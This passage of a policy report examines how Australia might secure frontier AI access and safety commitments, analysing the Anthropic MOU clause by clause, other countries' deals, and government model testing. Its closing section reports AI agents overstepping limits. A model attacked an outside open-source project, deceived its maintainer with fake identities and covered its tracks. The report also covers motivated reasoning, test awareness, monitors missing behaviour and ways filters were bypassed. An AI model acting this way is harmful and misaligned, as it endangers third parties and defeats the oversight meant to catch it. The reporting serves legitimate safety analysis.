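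How quickly a country can supply power may count for more. Merchant cites waits of four to seven years for a grid connection in Virginia, the centre of the American data-centre industry. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a country able to offer about a gigawatt within one to two years would have a good basis for asking a developer for equal access. Australia would have to make that offer before construction. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* also favours training centres, but warns that copyright law deters developers from training models in Australia.

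Security testing is harder to put into numbers. General testing is not scarce, since ten governments now belong to an international network of institutes that test AI, and British companies selling assurance services earned about £1 billion in 2024. Merchant wants Australia to specialise in tests that draw on secret intelligence, especially about cyberattacks, because few countries can share such material with the United States. Australia has a ten-year, A$9.9 billion programme called REDSPICE to expand its cyber agency, whose skills are close to those the tests require.

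Merchant also suggests that Australia lead a Five Eyes group to study openly available models from rival countries. This could make Australia useful, but hardly indispensable. The United States has its own testing centre and much larger intelligence agencies, and Merchant concedes that it could do the work itself or that another partner could move first. A developer that wants a classified test can turn to Washington, whose approval matters more to it than Australia's.

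### What other suppliers have obtained

The Netherlands is the standard example of a small country with a vital asset. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Chatham House calls this a geopolitical bargaining chip, but the country's concessions are easier to identify than its gains. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* notes that the Netherlands and Japan, which makes other essential chipmaking equipment, have both aligned their export controls with American policy. Japan's technology deal with Washington, described in the previous section, contains no commitment on access to frontier models.

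South Korea has more leverage over the developers themselves. Samsung and SK hynix make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it running. The American company Micron makes it too, but Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that the United States still needs the Korean firms. Anthropic has approached SK hynix about supplies for its own chips, according to Yu (2026) in *From models to chips*. A developer that wants memory has a commercial reason to listen to the South Korean government that it doesn't have to listen to a country that sells gallium.

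After the June order, commentators urged the Korean government to use the chip supply chain as leverage (Nam, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*). In July, President Lee Jae-myung hosted the heads of leading AI developers and Korean companies at a summit in San Francisco (AsiaOne, 2026, *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit*). The companies agreed on partnerships worth US$950 billion, by the count in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* (Yi, 2026). These include a partnership between Anthropic and Samsung's IT services company to supply Claude to businesses, according to *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* (Nam, 2026).

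These sales and investments are very large, but their headline terms don't guarantee equal access to models. In September, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that access to frontier models still depended on Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government. Korea is also paying for its own models through a national competition, which suggests that Seoul does not want to rely on memory chips alone.

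The Korean government could lose bargaining power if Korean companies' investments move memory production to the United States, even if the companies do well. According to Lee, SK hynix has been considering a US$45 billion investment in New York, which has met resistance. Chatham House recommends that governments have the power to block foreign takeovers of strategic AI assets, but this power would not stop a domestic company from building abroad.

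The United Arab Emirates, Chatham House's example of a well-negotiated alignment, may have come closest to trading assets for access. Leicht, however, told 80,000 Hours that the Emirates had been in no position to ask for much, because persuading Washington to let them import the chips was already difficult. Both accounts may be right, since access to chips can be a large concession even without a promise of future models. Leicht also said in the interview that no data centre deal yet included guaranteed parity, though he expected later ones to.

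Suppliers also compete with one another inside Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the AI supply chain. Seven countries, including Australia, Japan and South Korea, signed its declaration in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF (2026). A separate statement on expanding access to AI had 35 signatories. The Netherlands was absent at the launch, but The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a member.

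The Elcano Royal Institute says the declaration is non-binding and contains no new semiconductor policies. The Lowy Institute sees its vagueness as a temporary opportunity for Australia. The opportunity does seem temporary, because each new member may give Washington another source for what Australia sells. Only a country with a very unusual asset, such as ASML's machines, can ignore the growing membership.

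### Leicht's case for bottlenecks

Most of these examples concern things that go into AI. In early 2025, Leicht argued more broadly that as intelligence becomes cheap, the other limits on an economy matter more. An AI system may design a medicine in an afternoon, but someone still has to test it and build a factory to make it. A country that controls such a bottleneck has something to offer an AI power even if it makes no chips. His examples include industrial data, robotics in South Korea and Japan, and manufacturing in Germany.

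The security part of the argument treats AI as a multiplier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has an industrial capacity of 100 and AI triples what that capacity can produce, giving 300. An ally with a capacity of 40 and the same AI adds 120. To reach 420 alone, the United States would need a multiplier of 4.2. If China were close behind, Washington might find it easier to share its models with the ally than to improve them that much. Sharing would then serve American interests directly, so the ally would not need to make threats.

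This answers the zero-p problem better than Merchant's minerals do. Australia can ship gallium without access to a frontier model, but a factory cannot gain from advanced AI without access to it. But AI might also help the United States rebuild its own industry, which would make the ally unnecessary. Leicht replies that comparative advantage has a long history and that the United States cannot do everything at once during a race with China. His reply is reasonable for the next few years, but less so if AI automates the building of factories. He himself advises countries to negotiate early because he expects the terms to get worse.

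Leicht does not rule out threats. Talking to 80,000 Hours, he described a hypothetical group of middle powers that builds its own frontier model and needs American chips. To get them, the group could threaten to limit supplies of lithography machines and memory or, in the extreme case, to sell some of them to China. He also listed ways Washington could retaliate, including tariffs and less intelligence sharing, and thought the project would probably not happen. Countries with good ties to the United States have little reason to join, and Merchant's warning applies most to them.

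### What moves a developer

Australia's minerals can give it leverage with Washington, but they give it little with Anthropic or OpenAI. A developer buys or rents finished computing power and may never know where the gallium in the chips came from. It cares more directly about customers, electricity, researchers and its reputation. Merchant partly accepts this, since she treats minerals as leverage only in the negotiation between governments.

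Australia has little leverage as a customer because its market is small. It can become a better customer by using AI more intensively, though heavy use also makes a country more dependent. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly advises middle powers to compete on adopting AI in government and the economy. The Strategist expects training centres to attract leading researchers, but notes that the developers' Australian offices now deal mostly with sales and government relations. A public agreement with a respected government may improve a developer's reputation, but many other governments can offer the same benefit.

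Electricity and sites are the Australian assets that best match what developers want. Leicht therefore recommends bargaining with developers directly. A developer that has promised Australia equal access in return for a data centre risks losing the data centre's capacity if Washington restricts exports, so it has a reason to lobby for an exemption. This makes p in the earlier formula greater than zero for the developer, even if Australia never threatens the US government.

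His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that developers would be powerless once Washington decided to act. The June order is some evidence for that, since Anthropic was its target and could not prevent it. Leicht answered that such a security order differs from a rule that favours American businesses over foreign ones. He thinks lobbying can help against that kind of rule, because a model available to every American company cannot be very secret. For restricted models such as Mythos Preview, he expects access to depend mostly on shared security standards and on whether a foreign company has ties to China. Australia's intelligence links and strict rules for critical infrastructure would help it more in getting access to those models than its share of any mineral.

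## What the signed agreements commit each side to

Australia's first agreement with an AI developer commits neither side to much. Industry minister Tim Ayres and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei signed the memorandum of understanding in Canberra on 1 April 2026, and the Australian Government (2026) published the full text. The three-page document has no legal effect. It gives Anthropic no preference in government purchasing, grants or regulation, and it does not guarantee Australia access to any Anthropic model.

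### The Anthropic MOU clause by clause

No court will enforce the MOU, so its verbs are the best guide to how firmly Anthropic has committed itself. If a company writes that it "will" do something and then doesn't, the government can at least complain in public. "Intends" allows the company to change its plans, and "explore" requires little more than a conversation. The table uses these verbs to sort the clauses into duties, intentions and options.

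| Clause | Subject | Wording | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Australian law | "is committed to upholding Australia's laws and values" | Duty, though the law applies anyway |
| 2.1 | Safety | "Technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as the AI Safety Institute | Intention |
| 2.2 | Local presence and research | "will also explore opportunities" | Option |
| 3.1 | Economic data | "Drawing on Anthropic's Economic Index" to study AI's effects | Intention |
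| 3.2 | Energy | "welcomes opportunities to engage" on planning | Option |
| 3.3 | Data centres | "will align its Australian operations" with the government's Expectations | Duty |
| 4.1 | Infrastructure | "Forecasting infrastructure needs" for Australia and the region | Intention |
| 5.1 | Startups, education and skills | Support that "could include" work with two named bodies | Intention, with optional partners |
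| 5.2 | Local firms, researchers and workers | "intends to take steps" on access to infrastructure; "will promote and support" skills | Intention on access, duty on skills |
| 5.3 | Public service | "Explore opportunities for collaboration" | Option |

Clauses 2.1, 3.1, 4.1 and 5.1 have no main verb and depend on clause 1.4, where the parties "intend to cooperate", so the safety clause expresses only an intention. The clause's purpose is a "shared understanding" of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. It does not mention model testing, early notice of releases or incident reports.

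The Economic Index is Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, its family of models. The MOU singles out natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services for study. Only clause 5.3 addresses how the models should behave. It lists "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values" among things Anthropic and the public service might work on together.

Clause 3.3 is the firmest, and covers the Expectations of data centres that the government had published nine days earlier. Even this duty had nothing to apply to at first, because Anthropic had no data centre in Australia.

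The Australian Government shares the joint intentions but has no separate duties, and the closing paragraph allows it to make similar agreements with other companies. The MOU has no end date, timetable, named contacts or complaints procedure. The word "access" occurs once, in the clause about Anthropic's infrastructure. The MOU therefore gave Australia no claim to early use of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic did not breach the MOU when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

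### What each side wanted

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026) is a brief that officials prepared for ministers and the government later released under freedom of information law. Under "what we want", the brief lists encouraging Anthropic to invest and operate in Australia in line with the national interest, marking the signing, and stressing the need to manage AI's effects on the economy and society. Under "what they want", it lists a discussion of Amodei's views on AI and of opportunities to invest in Australia. Officials blacked out a second item on Anthropic's list.

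The government's list includes neither access to models nor safety. Elsewhere, the brief describes safety as a focus of the MOU and as one of the areas where the government hoped to "turn intent into action". A brief for one meeting can't show everything the government sought over months of talks, but it fits Merchant's criticism that Canberra pursues data centres and takes access to the models for granted.

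Officials expected the MOU to work like a "head agreement", which settles the outline of a deal and leaves the details to later contracts, so its vagueness was partly deliberate. Departments would "possibly" negotiate further arrangements with Anthropic, for instance on AI safety or the public service's use of AI. But the MOU does not oblige anyone to negotiate them, so Australia could end up with only the outline.

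The negotiation took several months. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, met Anthropic in the United States in August 2025 and discussed the MOU with Amodei at a summit in India in February 2026. In the second week of March, a senior official, Simon Writer, asked the company to discuss how the MOU could recognise the government's data centre Expectations, which had not yet been published. The department had already consulted Anthropic while writing the Expectations, and promised to send it a draft.

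Anthropic thus agreed to follow a policy it had been able to influence. This made the clause easier to accept, but officials still added a specific demand to the text within about three weeks. They might have done the same for incident reporting, which they were also thinking about. Their agenda for an hour-long technical meeting with Anthropic on safety included "reporting protocols" for a crisis that affects public safety.

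### What officials withheld

A second release by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources has 43 pages, many of them blank. Officials withheld a two-page document called "Engagement Architecture" because it would reveal internal deliberations. They withheld three pages of another document because of their commercial value, and two more three-page documents because someone had supplied the material in confidence.

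Officials also cut parts of the ministers' brief. The section on sensitivities is blank, under an exemption for damage to international relations, and passages near the discussion of data centres and copyright are blank too. In a separate briefing for the head of the department, officials blacked out everything under "Next steps for collaboration", which would have shown how they planned to build on the head agreement. Fifteen minutes of the hour-long technical safety meeting went to a topic that they withheld on security grounds.

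On 13 March Writer sent Anthropic a revised MOU and a confidentiality deed. A deed is normally enforceable in court, so this one may have been the most binding document in the negotiation. The released pages do not show whether anyone signed it.

Anthropic may therefore have made private commitments that go further than the MOU. If so, officials can use them, but Parliament and the public cannot judge whether the company has kept them.

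### Two public accounts of the same deal

Anthropic (2026) described stronger safety cooperation than the MOU does. It said it "will share our findings on emerging model capabilities and risks" and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. It compared the arrangement to those it has with safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, which it said involve early access and sharing of technical information. Clause 2.1 includes neither joint evaluations nor early access. Anthropic also said it would share Economic Index data with the government, whereas the MOU refers only to "drawing on" the index.

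The ministers, Ayres and Charlton (2026), were more careful in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, referring to the company's "intent" to work with the safety institute and to "options for future collaboration". But Wong and Shteyman repeated the stronger account in *'Better world'*, reporting for the news agency AAP that the company would share findings and take part in evaluations "under the agreement".

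The difference could help Australia, because officials can quote the announcement when they negotiate a more detailed arrangement with Anthropic. But the announcement is weaker than a joint text, because Anthropic wrote the promise by itself and can interpret it without Australia's agreement.

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told AAP that making Anthropic's models safe would not be enough if those of Google, OpenAI and others were not. He also urged the government to spend real money instead of relying on a non-binding MOU. The Medicare breach in June supported his first point, because the agent belonged to OpenAI, with which the federal government had no such agreement.

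### Agreements in Britain, Singapore and elsewhere

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its three agreements in full: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (all 2025). The Australian Government (2026) also published its MOU with Microsoft, which it signed on 23 April, three weeks after the one with Anthropic. The table draws on these texts, except for Singapore's row, which relies on press reports and statements by Anthropic.

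| Agreement | Safety testing | Access to models | Government use | Investment | Legal force | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia–Anthropic, April 2026 | Technical exchanges; no mention of tests | None promised | Options to explore | No sum | None | Full text |
| Australia–Microsoft, April 2026 | Exchanges on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities | None promised | Continues under a separate purchasing arrangement | Plans to add to A$5 billion announced in 2023 | None | Full text |
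| UK–Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued joint research on capabilities and security risks | None promised | Exploring tools for online public services | No sum | None | Full text |
| UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible programme for sharing technical information | None promised | Looking for uses across government | Possible role in data centre zones | None | Full text |
| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Joint research and information exchange | "Priority technical access" for the AI Security Institute | Possible engineering help and a government version of Gemini | No financial commitment | None; runs for 36 months | Full text |
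| Singapore–Anthropic, October 2026 | Testing, evaluation and exchanges on incident response | No priority before release | Included | No sum | No binding duty reported | Terms known from reports |

#### The three British texts

Google DeepMind made the strongest promise on access in any of these texts. It committed to give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models, without qualifiers such as "may" or "explore". But the MOU does not define that term, so the institute could receive a model a month before release or a day after, with or without the ability to examine its internal workings. British scientists also get priority access to a set of research tools, including AlphaGenome, which helps them interpret DNA.

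Google DeepMind signed a second MOU, on research, with the institute itself. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists access to the company's models, data and ideas, joint publications, and work on monitoring how models reason. The UK has a general agreement for the government and a more detailed one for the institute's specialists, which is roughly what Australian officials had in mind.

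OpenAI's agreement is much looser, since almost everything it offers on safety follows the words "may include". Anthropic's commits the company to continue its research with the UK AI Security Institute but does not require it to submit any particular model. That omission mattered in September 2026, when Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get new models from either company.

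The British government could object that both companies had departed from past practice, but it could not cite a clause they had broken. Putting the practice in writing would have been easier in 2025, when the companies were following it anyway.

#### Singapore's division of labour

Singapore made four agreements in five months and asked for different things in each. On 20 May 2026 it signed with OpenAI, which committed more than S$300 million to an applied AI laboratory and related programmes, according to the digital ministry's release *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore* (MDDI). An agreement with Google on the same day focused on using AI in areas such as health and education, according to w.media's *Google and Singapore ink MOU to deploy frontier AI at scale* (2026). Lee's *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) reports that Singapore and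 Microsoft agreed in June to work on testing frontier models.

Singapore's October agreement with Anthropic again covers safety. *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models 'on soil' in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026) quotes Michael Sellitto, the company's head of Asia-Pacific policy, who had also corresponded with Australian officials about their MOU. He said Singapore would not get Anthropic's models before their commercial release. He also said the company would inform governments of incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves the timing to Anthropic. Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt* lists incident response among the subjects of the technical exchanges, so on paper Singapore obtained more than Australia on this point.

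Unlike the OpenAI deal, Anthropic's MOU with Singapore came with no investment figure (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). Young and Yeo report that Singapore's institutions had already been working with Anthropic since 2023, including on a project that tested models for weaknesses in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil.

#### Korea, Japan and Microsoft in Australia

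South Korea's June 2026 MOU with Anthropic names particular tests. Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* reports that it covers safety risks in a Korean-language context and deliberate attempts to make autonomous agents misbehave. According to CMOtech Asia, Anthropic is to carry out the language evaluations with Korea's AI Safety Institute and share information on cyber threats involving AI. Asking for local-language tests is sensible, because a developer in San Francisco needs outside help to run them. Australia has no equally obvious request, although it could offer expertise in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander languages.

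Japan's arrangement is harder to assess. Anthropic said in its Australian announcement that it shares technical information with safety institutes including Japan's, but gave no terms.

Microsoft's Australian MOU is worded more firmly than Anthropic's. The company "commits to meeting" the data centre Expectations, "will help to strengthen" the energy supply and "will engage" in technical exchanges with the AI Safety Institute, including on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities. It also intends to study emotional dependency on companion chatbots. Anthropic's parent company signed its MOU directly, while the party to Microsoft's is its Australian subsidiary, which "may" bring in the parent company where appropriate.

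The largest figure in the Microsoft deal, an investment of A$25 billion, is not in the MOU. Ayres and Charlton welcomed the investment in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Microsoft* on the day of the signing. Officials had expected A$10–20 billion, according to documents released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). The MOU records only that Microsoft intends to keep investing, so a smaller investment would not contradict it. The MOU also omits the terms on which the government buys Microsoft's products, which are in a five-year purchasing arrangement that began on 1 July.

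### Whether Australia has signed with OpenAI or Google

The Australian Government does not appear to have an MOU with OpenAI. OpenAI has one with NEXTDC, an Australian data centre company, but it covers infrastructure and gives the government no rights. There is no public sign of a federal MOU with Google either, though the evidence on Google is thinner.

In April the Australian Government said it was open to similar arrangements with other leading companies. In the brief for the Amodei meeting, officials blacked out a phrase about the government's other dealings, so talks may already have been under way.

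South Australia made its own agreement with OpenAI in August 2026, when its premier, Peter Malinauskas, signed an MOU with the company's president, Greg Brockman, at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters (Godde, *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer*). Australian states run hospitals, schools and police forces, so a state agreement can affect many public services. But a state cannot negotiate for the federal AI Safety Institute or the intelligence agencies, and if several states sign separately, OpenAI will have less reason to offer the federal government a broader deal.

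### What has followed since April

The public record by early December 2026 is uneven:

- Safety exchanges (2.1): On 25 May, in the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which describes a separate agreement with the UK, Australia was still setting up its AI Safety Institute. There is no public evidence that the institute and Anthropic have evaluated a model together, or that Anthropic has shared findings with it.
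- Local presence (2.2): Anthropic has opened its Sydney office and appointed Theo Hourmouzis to lead its business in Australia and New Zealand, as Marketing-Interactive reported. It had announced the office in March, before the signing.
- Research (2.2 and 5.2): Anthropic announced A$3 million in credits for using Claude at the Australian National University, the Murdoch Children's Research Institute, the Garvan Institute and Curtin University. The projects are in medicine, computing education and data science. There is no public evidence of joint AI safety research with an Australian university.
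- Economic data (3.1): No study of the four sectors has come out under the MOU.
- Energy and data centres (3.2 and 3.3): Anthropic signed its lease near Brisbane in September. Nobody has published an assessment of the project against the Expectations.
- Regional infrastructure (4.1): There is no published forecast. In September, according to Information Age, the government's cyber chief was still pressing Anthropic and OpenAI to train models in Australia.
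- Startups and skills (5.1 and 5.2): Two days before the signing, Anthropic offered startups backed by venture capital up to US$50,000 each in credits. There is no public evidence of a programme with either of the bodies named in the MOU, the National AI Centre and the Future Skills Organisation.
- Public service (5.3): There is no published arrangement or joint project.

Anthropic announced most of its visible contributions on or before the day of the signing, and it would probably have done much of this without an MOU. Credits also cost a developer less than their face value and bring it new users. The safety clause is the hardest to judge, because institutes often keep test results confidential and Australia's institute had barely started work.

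The UK's first agreement, its February 2025 MOU with Anthropic, has been followed by more concrete work. The government chose Anthropic to help build and test an assistant for GOV.UK, its main public website. The assistant is meant to start by helping people find work and training. Anthropic says the project builds on the MOU.

Australia's home affairs minister also signed a second MOU with Microsoft on 9 June, soon after the first, covering secure cloud services, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to GovTech Review's *Microsoft signs MOU with government on cybersecurity and infrastructure* (2026). A head agreement should produce follow-on deals like this one, but the department's papers show that Home Affairs was already negotiating it in April.

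### A stronger clause on access

Australia's aim of capability parity could become a clause along these lines. The periods are only examples.

> Anthropic will offer each new model to Australian customers on the same day and terms as to comparable customers in the United States. If it first releases a model to selected users, it will judge Australian applicants by the same security criteria as American ones. If a US law or order prevents Anthropic from serving Australia, it will tell the Australian government within two days, unless the order forbids this, and will name the services that must stop. Where the law allows, it will keep the previous model running for Australian customers for at least six months.

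The first sentence sets a standard that customers can check by comparing release dates and prices. The second covers restricted models like Mythos Preview and would bar refusals based on nationality, though it would not guarantee anyone a place. The rest secures notice and time to adjust if Washington intervenes. Early access for the safety institute's tests needs a separate clause, because testers need a model before any customer has it.

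A developer has good reasons to refuse. It may not have enough computing power to serve every country on the first day, and in that case a promise to Australia would mean slower service for larger customers. Other governments would ask for the same clause, and once ten countries had it, the developer could no longer stage a release by region. It may also fear that the US government will object to a promise of equal treatment for foreigners, particularly for models with strong cyber capabilities.

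Australia could make the clause less demanding by limiting it to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies. These users need only a small share of a developer's computing power, and Australia already regulates their security. But most Australian businesses would then get no protection, so the government would have to decide whether to hold out for parity for the whole economy.

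### A stronger clause on incident reporting

OpenAI told the government about the Medicare breach about three months after it happened. A clause to prevent a similar delay might read:

Anthropic will notify a named Australian official within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one of its models, released or not, has entered an Australian computer system without permission, or that someone has used one to cause serious harm in Australia. In the first notice, Anthropic will state what it knows, which systems the incident affects and what it has done to contain the incident. It will provide a full account within 30 days and preserve the relevant records for a year. The government will keep the notice confidential as far as the law allows and not treat it as an admission of fault.

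The sentence about unreleased models is essential because a clause that covered only commercial products would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Koh notes that those agents had escaped from a test environment.

The reporting period starts when a company learns of an incident, so a company can't breach the clause without knowing that anything has happened. But this also means a company with poor monitoring can stay silent for months without breaching it. The government could reduce that risk by asking each developer to describe how it monitors its agents, which would also help the regulator decide where to look.

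Developers will object that early reports are often wrong, and that a mistaken warning can cause alarm or expose a weakness before anyone has fixed it. A two-stage report partly answers this objection. Liability is a harder problem, because a notice to one government may become evidence in a lawsuit, and investors may expect to be told at the same time. Customer contracts may also forbid the developer to disclose what happened on the customers' systems.

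A company might also worry that freedom of information requests would make its reports public. The releases about the MOU are somewhat reassuring because officials withheld whole documents they had received in confidence. The government could offer further protection in the separate, binding arrangements that the MOU allows for. Developers should also find reporting easier to accept than equal access, because it uses no computing power and they can report to every country without taking anything from their other customers.

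## Obtaining safety tests and risk information

A government that tests a model may find faults before they cause incidents, but it first has to get the model from the developer, often in a version that customers never see. The MOUs leave most of the details open. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best guide to how this testing works in practice, because it publishes a good deal about its methods and in 2026 described a test that went badly wrong.

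### How a government tests a company's model

A test usually has five steps:

1. The institute and the developer agree the scope: which model, which dangers, how long, and who may see the results. For a test of hacking skills, they also need rules on what the model may attack.
2. The developer gives access. Before release, testers often have little time and may get an unfinished version, such as the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 that AISI tested. After release they have more time, but any fault already affects customers.
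3. The testers set the model tasks. Some tasks measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a network. Others measure how easily a user can get around the safeguards. A third kind checks whether the model keeps to its limits when it has a chance to break them, which AISI considers "a significantly harder scientific problem".
4. The testers report to the developer, normally in private at first, so that it can close a gap before attackers hear of it. They may publish some of the results later.
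5. The developer decides what to do. It can fix the fault, delay the release, dispute the finding or ignore it. AISI gets its access through voluntary agreements, as CTech notes, so it has no power to order a change.

### Three kinds of access

Testers can learn a lot from the service that customers use, and they hardly need the developer's permission to test it. They can find out whether a member of the public could get the model's help with a weapon. But if the model refuses, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer.

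With the safeguards off, testers can measure what the model is able to do. This matters because someone may later steal the weights or find a way around the filters. Developers allow such tests only by testers they trust, and the results overstate the danger of the product on sale.

To answer some questions, testers need internal information such as training records, monitoring logs, the model's full written reasoning, or conversations with staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, which may teach a model to hide what it is doing. Testers who rely on that reasoning need to know this, and are unlikely to discover it by questioning the model.

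A government could ask a developer for terms like those Anthropic has agreed with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents it is investigating, and allows its employees to share confidential information with METR. The first agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

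On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team found that Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, was attacking a public software project unrelated to the test.

AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to find a protected piece of data. It did 122 runs across seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and left internet access on so that the models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside that scope in nine of its 43 runs.

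The worst case began when Mythos 5 failed to break into the simulated network directly. According to *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026), the model noticed that one of the servers sometimes contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to plant malicious code in a project there so that the server might download it. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

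AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and published its report a week later. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the runs live. AISI admitted that it had never told the models to leave outsiders alone, and that mistakes in some prompts had made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs whose prompts did not contain those mistakes.

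Outside experts quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagreed about how much to blame the institute. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Hobbhahn called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

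#### What the October follow-up added

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why the model had attacked people. Mythos 5 had described them as "personas", so it might have thought they were part of the exercise.

On a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and had no part in the test. In some runs they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer.

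With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

It also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often pointed to a file in the project that gives instructions to Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. Sometimes it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial. All the invalid reasons the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer of them, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers call it motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded models for finishing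 tasks on the basis of convenient beliefs, but they had no access to the training records that could confirm this.

The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
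| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models, including Mythos 5.1, do better in the last column, but the researchers could not tell whether they were better behaved or had noticed the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs that someone was testing its behaviour, while the newer models did so much more often. GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly gave up over practical obstacles and seldom because an attack would be wrong. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

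#### Anthropic's reply

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) carried Anthropic's first statement on 4 August, which was about the need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely. By the end of the month, Anthropic had attributed this incident and three others it had reported in July to weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

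The company published its own analysis of the AISI test on 23 October, the same day as the institute. According to Deutscher, the company suggested that the model's persistence was a kind of "momentum", in which the model's summaries and earlier actions implied that someone had already approved what it was doing.

The replays give this idea some support. Evidence about who would be hurt made no difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked, but an explicit prohibition cut the rate from every run to about one in eight. A model that assumes it has permission until someone tells it otherwise would behave roughly this way. Momentum doesn't explain the remaining attacks so well, though both explanations can be true.

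AISI's findings are also relevant to the incident reports that Australia wants, because a developer can't report behaviour that its monitor misses, however short the deadline. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that, in one of the earlier incidents, the monitor it used to review transcripts would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

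### Has government testing changed a frontier model?

It has changed the safeguards around several. The best documented cases are from 2025, and both companies described them that September.

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use websites on a person's behalf. It found two security flaws that, combined with an attack on the model, could let an outsider take control of the agent's session and act as the user on other sites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. From May that year, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes and training its filters further.

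Anthropic gave both institutes access to the filters it was developing for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found that they could get a request past the filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic fixed this flaw. They also found a general method of disguising harmful exchanges. Patching that one method would have left the underlying weakness in place, so Anthropic redesigned part of its system.

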